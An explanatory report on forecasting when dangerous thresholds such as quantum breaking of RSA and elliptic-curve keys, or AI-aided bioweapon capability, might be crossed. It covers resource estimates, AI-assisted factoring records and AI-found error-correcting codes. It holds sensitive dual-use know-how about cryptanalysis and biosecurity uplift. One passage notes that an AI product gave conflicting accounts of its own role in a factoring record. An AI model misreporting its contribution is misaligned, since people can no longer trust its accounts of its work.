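# Forecasting how AI-assisted research moves the timelines of other dangerous technical thresholds

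## What a forecast of a dangerous threshold consists of

A threshold forecast is an estimate of when a specified actor will be able to carry out a hazardous technical task at a specified cost. The task might be breaking the encryption that protects internet traffic or making a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Forecasters usually assume that research will continue at its past pace, but artificial intelligence (AI) is changing that pace.

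Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reports that the estimated size of a quantum computer able to break one standard encryption target fell from a billion hardware units in 2012 to a million in 2025. If such an estimate fell tenfold in one year, how far a forecaster should move the expected date of the break would depend on how fast quantum computers are growing and how much of the fall the forecaster had already expected.

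A forecast of this kind has four parts:

- a defined threshold, which says what counts as success, for whom and at what cost
- a requirement, meaning what the task needs
- a supply, meaning what the best existing equipment or people can provide
- a rate of change for the requirement and another for the supply

The actor crosses the threshold when supply meets the requirement. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026), a white paper led by Google's quantum computing group, describes hardware builders moving toward a "finish line" while better algorithms and error correction bring the line closer.

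### Public-key encryption and the quantum computer

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a linked private key that unlocks it. The keys also work for digital signatures: the owner signs with the private key and others check the signature with the public one, which is how a phone checks that a software update is genuine. An attacker could in principle compute the private key from the public key, so the system's security depends on how long that would take.

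RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but according to the US standards agency NIST's explainer *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, recovering them from the product could take a conventional computer billions of years. In RSA-2048, the common version, the product is 2,048 binary digits long.

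Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. A user takes a public starting point, adds it to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result. An attacker has to work out the secret number. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) explains that for a 256-bit curve, such as the one Bitcoin uses, the best general method on conventional computers needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them.

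Peter Shor discovered in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Each problem contains a repeating pattern, and the length of the repeat reveals the secret. Shor's algorithm puts the machine into a combination of many inputs and makes them interfere, so that a measurement yields information about the repeat. Simply measuring a combination of all the possible factors would return one of them at random, so popular accounts, including NIST's, are misleading when they describe the computer as sifting through all the factors at once. Shor's algorithm does not break encryption in which both sides already share a secret key, because that encryption does not depend on these problems.

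The basic unit of a quantum computer is the quantum bit, or qubit. Physical qubits, the hardware units, make frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one reliable logical qubit, which lets the machine find and fix errors as it runs. The number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit varies widely. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries much of the web's traffic, puts it at about a thousand for noisy superconducting machines whose qubits interact only with their neighbours. Designs built from movable atoms may need only a handful. A better error-correcting code can therefore shrink the physical machine without changing the algorithm that breaks encryption or the number of logical qubits it needs.

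A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one that could break public-key encryption now in use, such as RSA-2048, in a practical amount of time. No such machine is publicly known to exist. A resource estimate is a published calculation of how many qubits and how much time such an attack would need.

Post-quantum cryptography, the planned replacement, consists of encryption and signatures meant to withstand both quantum and conventional computers. Its main family relies on lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in space. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography’s Future Will Be Quantum-Safe. Here’s How It Will Work* (2022) explains that anyone given two points of a lattice can find more by adding and subtracting them, but finding one close to the origin is much harder. A patient person could do it by trial and error in two dimensions, but real systems use hundreds of dimensions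 and add random noise. The US standards ML-KEM, for establishing shared keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures, both rely on lattice problems. Confidence in them comes from years of failed attacks and could change. Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, reports a theoretical quantum attack, published on 30 November 2026, on the foundations of two post-quantum standards. The attack does not threaten systems in use.

### Whose threshold, and which date

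The question "When will quantum computers break encryption?" is too loose to forecast. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, an annual expert survey, asked about a machine able to break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. The time limit matters because, as Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* explains, machines that use fewer qubits generally take longer. A slow machine might break a key that has been public for years, since the attacker can wait for weeks, but be useless for intercepting a Bitcoin payment, which the network records in about ten minutes.

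The actor matters as much as the speed, because a first public demonstration, a first secret use and a machine that a small group can afford are separate thresholds that could be reached years apart.

Specialists disagree about whether secret use could come first. Parker (2023), in *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, thought it extremely unlikely that anyone would build such a machine in secret. A covert project would have to outpace a well-funded commercial industry. There were few leading specialists, and colleagues would notice if many of them stopped publishing. The machine might draw 125 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. Commercial uses such as simulating chemical catalysts would probably need smaller machines, so companies would build those first and announce them.

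By 2026 people close to the work were less sure. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their improved attack and expect research programmes to become less open as they approach the goal. They think the first sign of a code-breaking machine could conceivably be its effects on a blockchain. Cloudflare also expects progress to stop being public, and one of its executives pointed out in Fierce Network's *Q-Day just got closer* that a state building a machine for its own purposes would not announce it. Parker had already conceded that the argument from talent would weaken as the industry matured. The argument from electricity assumes a very large machine, so it weakens as the machine required gets smaller. The argument from commerce has held up better because, as Google notes, the improvements in error correction that reduce the resources needed for code-breaking also help chemistry.

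Affordability probably comes last. Cloudflare expects early quantum computers to be scarce and expensive, so their owners would save them for valuable targets, such as the master keys used to authenticate large numbers of websites. A foreign ministry would therefore be at risk before a local business. The ministry's date is effectively earlier still, because an adversary can record its encrypted messages today and read them once a machine exists. NIST says that integrating a new encryption standard into the world's systems has historically taken 10 to 20 years.

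A public demonstration is the easiest of these events to put a date on, but a poor one to wait for. Babbush and colleagues warn that if someone openly breaks a small 32-bit elliptic curve, the full 256-bit version may be broken before anyone who has not already changed systems has time to do so.

### Two lines that both move

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, Sevilla and Riedel (2020) fixed the requirement for breaking RSA-2048 at 4,100 logical qubits and extrapolated only the hardware, assuming that qubit numbers and error rates would keep improving exponentially. They put the chance of a suitable machine before 2039 below 5 percent. They considered their hardware assumptions generous and wrote that earlier arrival "would require faster progress than has yet been seen". That follows if the requirement stays fixed, but a better algorithm can lower it and bring the date forward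 while hardware stays on trend.

Dallaire-Demers and colleagues instead plotted the falling number of qubits required against the number that hardware makers' roadmaps project, and placed the threshold where the two curves cross. The hardware half of such a chart shows only what companies promise to build.

*Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) models the threat to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum more fully. It assumes that the requirement halves every 4 to 20 years and that the number of physical qubits in the best device doubles every 1 to 2.5 years. It also adds a delay of 2 to 12 years between having enough qubits and running a working error-corrected machine. A computer draws values from these ranges thousands of times and tallies the resulting dates. The range for the requirement looks slow, since the requirement for breaking RSA has halved about every sixteen months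 on average since 2012.

Gershteyn and Alber then combined the result with expert surveys, giving each equal weight, and admitted that they had no principled reason for that weighting. Raising the weight on the surveys from a quarter to three quarters raises the probability of a code-breaking machine by 2035 from about 8 to 24 percent.

Smooth growth in supply is an assumption, and it may not hold for quantum computing. Babbush and colleagues compare the field with the early car industry, when steam, electric and petrol engines competed and no single measure captured progress. They describe advances as coming in jumps, such as when a team first gets error rates low enough for error correction to work. If they are right, a doubling time fitted to past qubit counts is of little use for predicting progress in the years just before the threshold.

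These forecasts are all probabilities, and the way to test them is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20 percent chance, about one in five should occur. A threshold is crossed only once, so its date can't show whether a forecaster was calibrated. If a code-breaking machine appeared in 2035, Sevilla and Riedel's 5 percent estimate would look bad but wouldn't be refuted. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, or many smaller milestones along the way. Calibration also isn't enough to make a forecaster helpful, because someone who quotes the historical average for everything can be calibrated.

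### Biology has a list instead of a number

Forecasts about biological weapons have the same four parts, but the requirement has no common unit like the qubit. Someone trying to make a dangerous agent needs knowledge of the procedure, the hands-on skill to carry it out, a biological design, and materials and equipment. The attempt fails if any of these is missing, so making one easier to obtain moves the date only for people who were held back by that one.

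AI affects these items unequally. It can explain published knowledge to almost anyone, but it has more difficulty conveying skill, because much laboratory competence is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and struggle to write down. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) at the US weapons laboratory at Los Alamos see a large gap between describing a dangerous design with AI's help and executing it. The standard biology tests for AI models do not measure that gap. As Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, those tests cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a computer.

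Some researchers think the skill barrier is overrated. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows what a determined amateur can do in chemistry, which applies only partly to virology. The barrier is real, but more direct evidence indicates that AI lowers it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they can consult a language model, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

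Design used to require specialists who could run specialised software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, notes that AI agents can now operate such tools from plain-language instructions, so less skilled users can use them. AI helps least directly with materials, because it can give advice but can't supply reagents. But Romero-Severson and colleagues stress that biology has no bottleneck comparable to the fissile material in a nuclear weapon, and that much of the equipment is common.

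The forecast also depends on what the actor can already do. A scientist in a neighbouring field may have the practical laboratory skills and lack only some knowledge, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI can help such people work across disciplines. A complete beginner has more to learn. Evaluations summarised in the October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also found that AI's help varies between stages of weapons development.

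Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with AI than with the resources they had before. Studies such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) usually compare people using AI with people who have only the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues separate knowledge-based uplift, measured on paper, from "real uplift", measured at the lab bench. They also argue that uplift is not well defined until someone specifies the actor and the goal. The right measure might be whether a lone amateur can finish a protocol at all, or how much another actor can produce. Relative uplift also has to be read alongside the baseline, because doubling a success rate from 1 to 2 percent is the same relative uplift as doubling it from 30 to 60 percent, but the danger is very different.

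### How AI moves a date

AI can bring a threshold closer by lowering the requirement, by raising the supply, or by opening a route that nobody had counted.

Lowering the requirement means finding a better method, such as a version of Shor's algorithm or an error-correcting code that needs fewer qubits. Researchers call this algorithmic progress when it involves no change in equipment. It can happen suddenly because nobody has to build anything, and a published method lowers the requirement for everyone at once.

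Raising the supply means better quantum hardware or, in biology, more capable people. This is usually slower than lowering the requirement, because machines take time to build and skills take time to practise. In biology the two are easy to confuse, because a model that talks a novice through a procedure might seem to make either the task easier or the novice more capable. Counting this help as supply, and only changes in the procedure itself as changes in the requirement, avoids counting it twice.

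The two can also happen together. Cloudflare describes hardware, error correction and software as separate fronts on which progress compounds. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) goes further and treats AI as a likely source of advances in both quantum algorithms and quantum machines. It compares three levels of help from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most intellectual tasks, with a baseline without it. The comparison is sensible, but the dates deserve little weight because the model and the paper's cross-check both depend on the same unproven conjecture.

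A threshold can be reached by a route that the forecast omits, and the original requirement then no longer matters. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers broke a promising post-quantum cryptographic scheme with an ordinary laptop in the summer of 2022. No forecast based on qubit counts could have predicted this. *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing* (Alspach, 2026) reports security experts' concern that AI models may speed up the discovery of such weaknesses well before large quantum computers arrive. A model that compares one requirement with one supply assigns this possibility zero probability, so the forecaster has to estimate it separately and add it in.

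## The falling cost of breaking RSA, 1977 to 2026

For almost fifty years, researchers have published estimates of what it would take to break RSA. Until 2026 they lowered those estimates largely without AI, so their earlier rate of progress is a baseline for judging later, AI-assisted results.

### The RSA-129 challenge

In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public and offered $100 to readers who could decrypt a short message by factoring a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. The blog post *A Factorization From “The Art of Computer Programming”* (epistemologist, 2025) mentions a prediction that RSA-129 would "take millions of years to break". The column itself gave a far higher estimate, from Ron Rivest, of 40 quadrillion years for a number a few digits shorter. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the answer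 in April 1994, after about 600 volunteers had lent them some 1,600 computers over the internet for roughly eight months.

Both better methods and better computers contributed to the error, and a rough calculation can separate them. The volunteers' machines did about 5,000 years of work for a computer executing a million instructions per second, the speed of a good minicomputer in 1977. The 1994 method therefore cut the time needed on one such machine from 40 quadrillion years to 5,000, a factor of about 8 trillion. Using faster computers, and many of them at once, cut it further to eight months, a factor of about 7,500. Counted in powers of ten, the method accounts for about three quarters of the error. Its share would be larger if Rivest had a faster computer in mind.

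Most of the error in the method didn't depend on later discoveries. In the 1978 paper that set out RSA, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman gave a formula for the running time of the fastest factoring algorithm they knew, an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel. At their assumed speed of a million operations per second, the formula gives about 20,000 years for RSA-129, so the famous figure was already trillions of times too high by the best method its author could cite six months later. The 1994 team used a newer algorithm, Carl Pomerance's quadratic sieve, but it can't have contributed more than a small part of the 8-trillion-fold fall. These comparisons are only rough, because the operations in the formula and the instructions in the 1994 total are different units.

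A requirement of this kind is at best an upper limit, because it is calculated for one method and a better method would need fewer resources.

### Four estimates for a quantum computer

Shor's algorithm appeared in the same year that RSA-129 fell, and it gave forecasters a second requirement to follow, counted in qubits.

Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012), in *Surface codes*, roughly estimated that factoring a 2,000-bit number, close to the size of RSA-2048, would take about a billion physical qubits running for about a day. Their design used the surface code, an error-correction scheme in which qubits sit on a flat grid and interact only with their immediate neighbours. The calculation itself needed about 4,000 logical qubits, each made from some 14,500 physical ones, for a total of 58 million physical qubits, less than 6 percent of the machine. Nearly all the rest produced what specialists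 now call magic states, special quantum states that the computer uses up whenever it performs certain operations. Producing magic states with fewer qubits could therefore greatly shrink the machine without changing Shor's algorithm.

Seven years later, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) reduced the figure to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. They combined several known arithmetic shortcuts with new ones and cut the number of the most resource-intensive operations more than tenfold. They warned that their results were rough estimates, with large uncertainties that the precision of their tables did not reflect.

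In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) then reduced the requirement to under a million qubits and under a week. His detailed calculation gives 897,864 qubits and just under five days, and he rounded both up to leave some slack.

In February 2026, researchers at Iceberg Quantum, a company in Sydney, estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits. Their paper, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), replaced the surface code with a family of codes that pack many logical qubits into one block. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson called it serious work and found the claim plausible, though he had not checked the details. Another company, Oratomic, soon lowered the estimate to about 10,000 qubits, but Physics World notes that such a machine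 would need 120 years to break RSA-2048.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Error rate per operation | Qubit connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | about 1 billion | about 1 day | 0.1% | nearest neighbours |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, fast version | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | nearest neighbours |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019, slow version | 16 million | 6 days | 0.1% | nearest neighbours |
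| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under 1 week | 0.1% | nearest neighbours |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026, slow version | 94,000 | up to 1 month | 0.1% | longer range, within a fixed distance |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026, faster version | 135,000 | up to 1 week | 0.1% | longer range, within a fixed distance |

All of these figures describe machines that correct errors about once every microsecond, which suits superconducting hardware.

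### Why the figures are hard to compare

The falls in qubit count in 2025 and 2026 come partly from allowing the machine more time. The 20-fold drop between 2019 and 2025 compares an eight-hour attack with a five-day one, which runs about fifteen times as long. Compared with the slower 2019 design, the drop is about 18-fold. Total machine use, measured as qubits multiplied by days, fell much less, from 5.9 million qubit-days for the eight-hour design to about 4.5 million for the 2025 design.

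The February 2026 headline has the same problem. With a limit of one week, the requirement fell from about 900,000 qubits to 135,000, which is closer to a sevenfold reduction than a tenfold one. Adding qubits can also shorten the runtime. Webster and colleagues calculate that a machine with a million qubits would finish in eight hours, compared with five days in Gidney's estimate.

The larger difficulty is that the 2026 design requires a different kind of hardware. Its codes work only if qubits can interact with others beyond their immediate neighbours. Machines built from movable atoms allow this naturally, but superconducting chips don't. Hengyun Zhou, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Physics World that superconducting machines might eventually adopt such codes with some extra overhead, though he was thinking more than ten years ahead. The design also needs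 an ordinary computer to interpret the error signals while the machine runs. Webster and colleagues simulated this step with an accurate method but didn't try to make it fast enough, which they left to later work. Their design needs fewer qubits, but its wiring and probably its control system are harder to build, and a chart of qubit counts doesn't show either difficulty.

Hardware speed affects the number of qubits needed even more than connections do. Trapped ions and neutral atoms typically take about a millisecond per round of error correction, a thousand times longer than superconducting qubits. At that speed and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the 2026 design needs 9.5 million qubits to finish in a month. Across all the combinations of speed, error rate and deadline in the same paper, breaking one RSA-2048 key takes between 53,000 and 108 million qubits.

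Lower error rates also reduce the number of qubits needed. In 2012 Fowler and colleagues calculated that errors ten times rarer would cut their estimate from a billion qubits to about 130 million. Because better hardware can also raise the number of qubits available, a forecaster who draws separate trend lines for qubits needed and qubits available risks counting an improvement in error rates twice. Google noted in 2025 that the assumed error rate of 0.1 percent was still slightly better than its own machines achieved.

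The fairest comparison fixes the time limit at about a week, the error rate at 0.1 percent and the cycle time at a microsecond. Under those assumptions, the number of qubits needed to break RSA falls from 16 million in 2019 to 900,000 in 2025 and 135,000 in 2026, though the 2026 figure depends on longer connections between qubits.

### Where the savings came from

Between 2019 and 2025, better algorithms and better error correction contributed about equally to shrinking the machine needed to break RSA. The number of logical qubits, which depends only on the algorithm, fell 4.4-fold, from about 6,200 to about 1,400. The physical machine shrank 20-fold overall, which leaves a factor of about 4.5 for error correction. This split is approximate because the 2025 design runs more slowly and so can produce magic states at a lower rate, which also reduces its size.

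The algorithmic half began in 2024, when Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed that a quantum computer could work with fewer logical qubits than the target number has bits, which specialists had widely assumed was impossible. Their method calculates an approximate answer instead of an exact one. It needed about a sixth as many logical qubits as the 2019 design, but about a thousand times as many operations. Within about a year, Gidney had cut that increase in operations to roughly a factor of two. A forecaster who read only the 2024 paper could reasonably, but wrongly, have dismissed the method as too slow to matter.

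One improvement in error correction tripled the density at which the machine can store idle logical qubits. Another reduced the space needed for magic states. Google's researchers published the first in 2023 and the second in 2024, well before Gidney combined them with the new arithmetic.

Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the qubit count by another factor of ten without changing his physical assumptions. Nine months later, Webster and colleagues reached an estimate almost ten times lower. They kept a version of his algorithm, spread its work across parallel units, and got most of the reduction in qubits from the new codes. Those codes need longer connections than Gidney assumed, so his statement still holds, but without its condition it would have been a bad forecast. Gidney supported phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030 because, in his words, "I prefer security to not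 be contingent on progress being slow".

Some real advances in theory have not changed the requirement. In August 2023 Oded Regev of New York University published a quantum factoring method whose number of operations grows roughly as n^1.5 for an n-bit number, compared with n² for Shor's algorithm. This advantage is asymptotic, meaning that it applies to very large numbers and may not hold at the sizes in use. The new method also has to run many more times, and decades of tuning have made Shor's algorithm very efficient at practical sizes. *A Quantum Leap in Factoring*, in Communications of the ACM, reports a preliminary analysis by Martin Ekerå, which found that existing versions of Shor's algorithm outperform Regev's method at both 2,048 and 8,192 bits.

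### The pace before AI

The reductions in the table count as human work because people came up with the main ideas. Language models could not have helped in 2012 or 2019. Gidney credits the 2025 reduction to earlier papers by human researchers, and Webster and colleagues credit theirs to new codes and ways of operating them. Neither paper lists AI as a source of its reduction. Some of the researchers may have used a chatbot to check code or algebra, which papers don't always record.

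On average, researchers halved the requirement about every 14 months between 2012 and 2019, and about every 17 months between 2019 and 2025. Progress was less steady than these averages suggest. Gidney and Ekerå list another 2019 estimate, by Vlad Gheorghiu and a colleague, of 170 million qubits. Its assumptions differ somewhat, but if it is roughly comparable, nearly seven years of work had cut the requirement about sixfold, and a single paper soon cut it more than eightfold again. The reduction from Gidney's estimate to Iceberg Quantum's was about as large and took nine months.

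A tenfold drop within a year is therefore no larger than what people have achieved without AI, so the size of a drop alone can't show that AI caused it. Several such drops in quick succession, or a record of what the AI system contributed, would be better evidence.

### Classical records as a control

The factoring records on ordinary computers are a useful comparison because AI helped break them in 2026 without any advance in the mathematics.

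The numbers come from factoring challenges that the company RSA set. The names on its original list of 1991 count decimal digits, while those it added in 2001 count binary ones, so RSA-270 and RSA-896 are two different numbers of almost the same size. A team of six factored the 829-bit RSA-250 in February 2020, using about 2,700 years of work on a single processor core. That record stood for more than six years. According to the monitoring site *Has RSA-2048 been broken?* (2026), three larger numbers then fell within three months:

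- RSA-260, with 862 bits, to Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition in early September
- RSA-896 to Stephen Weis of Anthropic on 19 September
- RSA-270, with 895 bits, to Lu in November

The standard method for numbers of this size, the general number field sieve, dates from around 1990, and the 2026 records used it too. The hardware changed, and the software had to be adapted to it. Weis (2026) reports in *RSA-896* that he factored the number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Claude helped Weis adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) also attributes the result to coordinated computing capacity, not a new algorithm.

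The first reports on RSA-260 were wrong about AI's role. A day after the announcement, Hall (2026) wrote in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly used no AI. Lu had joked about "good old paper and pencil", and Cognition's staff and its AI product gave conflicting accounts. By December, the monitoring site was describing an AI-assisted conversion of the software to GPUs.

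Emmanuel Thomé, who had worked on RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation and was "certainly feasible". A specialist who knew the method would therefore not have revised the forecast for RSA-2048 at the news. The work needed to factor a number grows much faster than the number's length. By the monitoring site's extrapolation, RSA-1024, an older key size that is still in some use, needs about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, and RSA-2048 needs about 35 billion times as much as RSA-896, or something like a trillion GPU-years. The site warns that this is an order-of-magnitude figure and ignores practical limits such as memory.

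The records do change who can reach the lower thresholds. Lu estimated the cost of factoring RSA-260 at about $400,000, according to a passage quoted on the technology forum Hacker News. That is a small sum for a company or a government, though not for a hobbyist. Smaller actors have benefited from such a spread before. In 2009, someone used software found on the internet to factor the 512-bit key that protected Texas Instruments' TI-83 graphing calculator, according to *Integer factorization records*.

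AI increased the supply of computing power by helping engineers get more out of existing chips. The number of operations the method requires stayed about the same, so the threshold for RSA-2048 on ordinary computers hardly moved.

### The JVG claim

In March 2026 a much larger drop appeared to follow. Jesse, Victor and Gharabaghi announced the "JVG algorithm" and claimed that it could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 5,000 physical qubits in about 11 hours. Adding this claim to the chart would have shown the qubit requirement falling almost 20-fold in a month.

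Experts rejected it because it left out most of the computation required. The hardest step in Shor's algorithm is calculating a long series of values, all at once, inside the quantum computer. Aaronson, in *The “JVG algorithm” is crap*, points out that the new proposal has an ordinary computer calculate these values beforehand and then load them into the quantum machine. For RSA-2048, there would be more values than atoms in the observable universe. If anyone could write such a list, an ordinary computer could find the repeating pattern in it without a quantum computer.

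The method works on very small numbers, which made the demonstration look convincing. A reader commenting on Schneier's security blog (2026) noted that the largest number tested was 1,363, which has 11 binary digits. Each further digit at least doubles the list. Webster and colleagues also moved some of the work to an ordinary computer, but in their design that computer interprets error signals, a task that grows manageably with the size of the quantum computer. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster has to check both how many qubits the quantum computer needs and how the work outside it grows.

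## AI search for cheaper quantum attacks on elliptic curves

People lowered the RSA estimates largely without AI. In 2026, researchers also lowered the estimates for elliptic curves, and some of those researchers gave AI part of the credit. The elliptic curve estimates in this section are all for a 256-bit curve, such as the one Bitcoin uses.

### Google's withheld circuits

At the end of March 2026, Babbush and colleagues estimated that a superconducting quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key in 18 to 23 minutes. One version of their attack needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. The other needs 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Half the work depends only on the curve, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing a public key. That is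 close to the roughly ten minutes Bitcoin takes to record a payment.

The hardware assumptions, including an error rate of 0.1 percent, resemble those behind the 2025 estimate for RSA. The estimated running time also depends on control electronics that react within 10 microseconds.

Earlier designs used few qubits or few gates, but not both. The design by Clémence Chevignard and colleagues needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Daniel Litinski's 2023 design needed about 200 million gates, but more than twice as many logical qubits and some 9 million physical ones. Google's "nearly 20 fold" reduction in physical qubits is measured against Litinski's figure, but his machine was photonic, so the reduction reflects different hardware as well as better circuits. The logical qubit and gate counts are easier to compare. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic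 Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gives the improvement over Litinski as a factor of two to three in each count. Multiplying the two gives a factor of four to nine, so the tenfold improvement that Google and the press reported is a generous rounding.

AI doesn't appear to have produced this result. Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) that he found the more efficient method about a year before June 2026, and he doesn't mention AI. The estimate was therefore published some ten months after the discovery, so a chart that dates improvements by publication would place this one too late. The delay arose partly because Gidney is slow to write up results and partly because he met objections to publishing this one.

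Google's team released the totals but not the circuits. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* mentions contact with the US government before the release. The team instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to convince others that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that performs the most computationally demanding step of the attack correctly on about 9,000 random inputs. The totals for the whole attack follow from that step by a fairly simple calculation. The figure of 500,000 physical qubits also depends on hardware assumptions, which the proof doesn't cover.

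Google had kept its circuits secret, but on 1 June André Schrottenloher, who had worked with Chevignard on the 2024 method that later shrank the RSA estimate, published circuits with about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer gates. Gidney had expected something like this, because Google's earlier papers contained the key ideas and everyone knew from the announcement that a solution existed. He now favours open publication, although the white paper he co-wrote had called it "prudent to stop publishing details". As a rough measure of human speed, a specialist who knew that a better circuit existed needed about two months after the announcement to match it.

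### The Oratomic design

On the same day as Google, researchers at Caltech and Oratomic, a company several of them founded, proposed a much smaller and slower machine. Its qubits are neutral atoms that lasers hold in place and move. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the fastest version would take 10 days, described in the abstract as "just a few days". The smallest version would take three years, according to Physics World.

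| Machine for a 256-bit curve | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumptions about speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting (Google) | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 1 microsecond per round of error correction |
| Neutral atoms, smallest | about 10,000 | about 3 years | 1 millisecond per round, operations in sequence |
| Neutral atoms, middle version | about 12,000 | 264 days | 1 millisecond per round, operations in sequence |
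| Neutral atoms, fastest | about 26,000 | 10 days | 1 millisecond per round, many operations at once |

The two March results are not independent, because Cain and colleagues used Google's circuits with their own machine design. The logical requirement is therefore the same, and only the hardware and error correction differ. Plotting 500,000 and then 26,000 on one chart would make a change of machine look like a further fall in the requirement.

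The atomic machine must also meet requirements beyond its qubit count. It is assumed to take one millisecond per round, but recent experiments needed several. The 12,000-qubit version requires an error rate of about 0.07 percent. The 26,000-qubit version assumes the computer can carry out up to 130 Toffoli gates at once, and the team calls its figures preliminary. Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits told Physics World that the smallest design relies mostly on components that laboratories have shown to work separately, whereas the fast one needs future innovation.

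Endurance is another problem, because a ten-day run at one round per millisecond takes more than 800 million rounds. Mark Saffman of Infleqtion, a competitor, said in Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* that he would first like to see a million rounds on 100 or 1,000 qubits. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but have not computed with them. Error-corrected processing has used at most about 500 atoms.

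AI helped with the error correction. According to Quanta Magazine, Qian Xu identified a promising type of error-correcting code, and Robert Huang and his students gave a language model a mathematical description of it and asked for better codes of that type. The code in the paper stores one logical qubit in about 3.5 atoms, compared with 12 physical qubits in an earlier high-performing code. The model also found an efficient decoder, an algorithm that identifies which errors have occurred. Team members then devised the methods for computing with the protected qubits.

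In *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Huang said he had used OpenEvolve, an open-source tool that has language models propose many variants of an algorithm and then develops the best ones. He had not expected it to find anything useful, but he thought that without it the team would probably have tried a few ideas and concluded that the project was impossible. The researchers then spent months checking the result. John Preskill, a co-author and one of the field's most prominent theorists, was surprised by how far the qubit count fell, but said that people were still the main drivers, "asking the right questions and then guiding the AI".

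The draft paper didn't mention AI's part in the key results, though Dolev Bluvstein, Oratomic's chief executive, said the team planned a follow-up about it. The two press accounts agree and are quite specific, but they rely on people who are building a company around the design. An outsider can't tell from them how much of the reduction in the resources needed for the attack came from the AI search.

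### The thousandfold claim

A claim that AI cut the resources needed for the attack a thousandfold comes from the same interview. Huang told Ostrovsky that the team's key algorithms had at first performed "about 1,000 times worse". His baseline was the team's own early attempt rather than the best published design, and a poor first attempt makes any later improvement look large. He was also describing parts of the design, not the resources needed for the whole attack.

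A comparison with earlier publications gives a much smaller number. The clearest comparison available is for RSA-2048 on neutral atoms, with the same assumption of one millisecond per round. An earlier design needed 19 million qubits for about a week, or about 133 million qubit-days. The fast Oratomic design needs about 102,000 qubits for 97 days, or about 10 million qubit-days. If the preliminary figures hold, total machine use fell about 13-fold. The number of qubits fell about 190-fold, but the calculation takes 14 times as long. Part of the 13-fold gain came from codes, circuits and parallel methods that people had developed.

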